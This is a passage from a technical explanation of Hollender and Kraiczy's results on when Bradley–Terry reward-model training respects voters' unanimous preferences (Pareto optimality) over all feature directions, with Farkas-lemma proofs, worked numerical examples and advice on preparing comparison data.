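The comparison with Bradley–Terry has two other weaknesses. First, the researchers applied the same limits on $\theta$ to both methods and stopped Bradley–Terry after at most 100 iterations. The limits hardly matter for the linear program, which requires gaps of only $10^{-5}$, but they can tightly constrain Bradley–Terry. Second, the researchers didn't test Bradley–Terry on majority labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the linear program and how much from training on majorities.

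### Unanimity about unseen responses

PO as Ge and colleagues define it covers only candidates that the voters have ranked. Hollender and Kraiczy extend it to every possible comparison.

Their extension relies on linear voters. Let voter $i$ have the parameter vector $v_i$. The voter prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when $\langle v_i, x_a - x_b \rangle > 0$, so only the direction of the difference between the feature vectors matters. A vector $\theta$ satisfies PO over all directions if, for every direction $x$,

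$$\text{if } \langle v_i, x \rangle > 0 \text{ for every voter } i, \text{ then } \langle \theta, x \rangle > 0.$$

Suppose at least one direction $x_0$ is unanimously preferred, since otherwise the condition requires nothing. Then $\theta$ satisfies it exactly when

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i \quad \text{with every } \lambda_i \geq 0 \text{ and at least one } \lambda_i > 0.$$

One half of the proof is immediate. If $\theta$ has this form and every voter prefers $x$, then $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ is positive because it is a sum of nonnegative terms, at least one of which is positive.

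The other half uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If $\theta$ is not a nonnegative combination of the $v_i$, the lemma gives a vector $z$ with $\langle v_i, z \rangle \geq 0$ for every voter and $\langle \theta, z \rangle < 0$. Some voters may be indifferent to $z$, but all of them strictly prefer $z + \varepsilon x_0$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, $\langle \theta, z + \varepsilon x_0 \rangle$ is still negative, so $\theta$ violates PO. Any $\theta$ that satisfies PO is therefore a nonnegative combination of the $v_i$, and the weights cannot all be zero because PO requires $\langle \theta, x_0 \rangle > 0$.

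In the six-candidate example, the voters' vectors can be $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Their nonnegative combinations are the vectors with $\theta_2 \geq 0$ and $\theta_1 \leq \theta_2/3$. The Bradley–Terry fit, $(0.42, 0.09)$, lies well outside this region. The condition also conflicts with PMC for the candidates $p$, $q$, $s$ and $o$, because every linear reward that matches the majority ranking misjudges a new response that all three voters would prefer.

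The result closely resembles a theorem in welfare economics. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) credits the theorem to John Harsanyi (1955) and notes that his original proof contained a mistake. Harsanyi considered people and a social planner who all rank lotteries by expected utility. If the planner respects the people's shared preferences, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, up to a constant. Expected utility is linear in outcome probabilities, so the difference between two lotteries plays the same role as the difference between two feature vectors.

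PO allows some weights to be zero, so copying one voter's vector satisfies it. A stronger Pareto condition also applies when some people are indifferent and the rest agree. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) shows that this stronger condition makes every weight positive. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses Farkas' lemma to prove a similar result for combining the preferences of two groups. The Pareto condition does not determine the size of each weight in any of these cases.

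### Training on every direction equally

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a better set of comparisons would lead ordinary training to such a combination. In their ideal case, the differences between candidates cover all directions uniformly and all have length 1, and every voter judges every one of them. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \int_{\langle v_i, x \rangle \geq 0} \ell(-\langle \theta, x \rangle)\, dx,$$

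where $x$ ranges over the unit vectors that voter $i$ prefers. Their theorem states that the $\theta$ that minimises this loss satisfies PO over all directions. It applies to convex, nondecreasing losses that are bounded below and have a positive slope at zero, provided at least two voters have different directions. If all voters had the same direction, lengthening $\theta$ could lower the loss forever.

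The proof relies on symmetry. Because no direction is special, voter $i$'s loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to $v_i$, and for a fixed length it falls as $\theta$ turns towards $v_i$. Suppose $\theta$ gives a negative reward to a direction $x$ that every voter prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy add a suitable multiple of $x$ to $\theta$ and rescale the result to the original length of $\theta$. This turns $\theta$ towards every $v_i$, so every voter's loss falls and the original $\theta$ was not optimal.

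For the Bradley–Terry loss, the optimum has a simple form. Let $p_i$ be the share of voters with vector $v_i$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\int x\, \sigma(\langle \theta, x \rangle)\, dx = \sum_i p_i \int_{\langle v_i, x \rangle \geq 0} x\, dx,$$

where the integral on the left covers all unit vectors. By symmetry, that integral points in the direction of $\theta$. The integrals on the right point in the directions of the $v_i$ and have equal lengths. So $\theta$ points in the direction of the weighted average of the voters' unit vectors,

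$$\sum_i p_i \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

which is a nonnegative combination and satisfies PO by the Farkas argument. (If the average is zero, then $\theta = 0$, but a zero average is impossible when the voters share a preferred direction.)

This result can still hold when the labels contain random errors. If the chance that a voter prefers a direction depends only on the voter's reward for it, and rises with that reward, each integral on the right still points along $v_i$, though less reliable voters get smaller weights.

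### PMC still fails

The same formula shows why ideal data do not produce PMC. Suppose 60 percent of voters have the vector $(1, 0)$ and 40 percent have $(0, 1)$. A majority prefers every direction with a positive first entry, so PMC over all directions requires $\theta$ to point along $(1, 0)$, but Bradley–Terry training returns a multiple of $(0.6, 0.4)$. For the difference $(1, -2)$, the majority's reward is 1, but the fitted reward is negative.

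Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure occurs for every strictly convex loss that meets the theorem's other conditions. When two perpendicular groups are equally large, symmetry puts the optimum halfway between them. A small change in the groups' sizes moves the optimum only slightly, but PMC requires it to jump to the larger group. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable here, since many applications call for a compromise.

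### Uneven lengths

Uniform directions do not guarantee PO if the lengths of the comparisons vary with direction. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this with an example in which two groups of almost equal size are nearly opposite and the lengths trace out an ellipse.

In a less extreme version, vertical comparisons are twice as long as horizontal ones, and an ellipse gives the lengths in between. Sixty percent of voters have the vector $(1, 1)$ and the rest have $(-1, -0.95)$. Both groups prefer the direction $(-0.98, 1)$, which they value at 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. The Bradley–Terry fit is about $(0.28, 0.24)$, which gives this direction a reward of about −0.03. A longer comparison produces a larger reward gap for the same weight, so the fit gives the second feature too little weight. With equal lengths, the fitted reward for this direction would be positive.

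The two groups disagree about more than 99 percent of directions, so this violation affects very few comparisons. The theorem also holds when lengths vary, if their distribution is the same in every direction and for every voter, because averaging over the lengths gives another loss of the kind it covers.

### Improving real comparison data

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that developers run PCA on the normalised differences between responses to see whether some directions dominate. Developers can rescale the differences to equal length within the loss. An uneven spread of directions is harder to correct, and developers may need to give rare directions more weight or collect new comparisons.

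Some imbalances in the data don't need correcting. If we double a feature and halve its weight in $\theta$ and in every voter's vector, the rewards stay the same, and so do the loss and the unanimous preferences. The theorem therefore also covers data that a linear change of features would turn into the ideal case. Such data can vary far more along some axes than others, as long as the lengths and directions are related in the way a linear change would produce.

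Normalising the lengths of the feature differences can do harm when their directions are uneven. Suppose a developer starts with ideal data and doubles the second feature. If 60 percent of voters have the vector $(1, 1)$ and the rest have $(-0.95, -1)$, both groups prefer $(1, -0.98)$, and Bradley–Terry training recovers this preference. If the developer then rescales all the differences to length 1, their directions remain uneven, and training reverses the preference. It seems safer to transform the features first, so that the differences vary equally in every direction, and then normalise the lengths.

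Reweighting cannot add directions that are missing from the data. With 768 features, even a large training set covers the possible directions sparsely, and a developer can only compare responses that a language model or a person has written. Labels are easier to collect when the voters are principles, because an AI judge can score the same pair against each one with little effort. Human annotators have to spend more time labeling for every new direction.

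Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many random comparisons are enough. Exact PO over all directions is probably too strict a target for finite data. With three principles and 768 features, the nonnegative combinations of the principles' vectors fill only a three-dimensional region, and almost any sampling error moves $\theta$ out of it. Some unanimous direction then gets the wrong sign, but such directions may be very rare. For example, if the three vectors are perpendicular and $\theta$ is their average plus an error perpendicular to all three and one tenth as long as the average, $\theta$ reverses only about one in 3,000 unanimous directions. A bound on this rate would be more useful to a developer than knowing only whether $\theta$ satisfies PO exactly.

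When the voters are a few principles, developers could also fit a separate linear reward to each principle's comparisons and add the rewards with nonnegative weights. By the Farkas argument, every linear reward that satisfies PO over all directions is such a sum, so this approach excludes none of them. It requires accurate estimates of each principle's reward vector rather than uniform comparisons, and developers must choose the weights openly.
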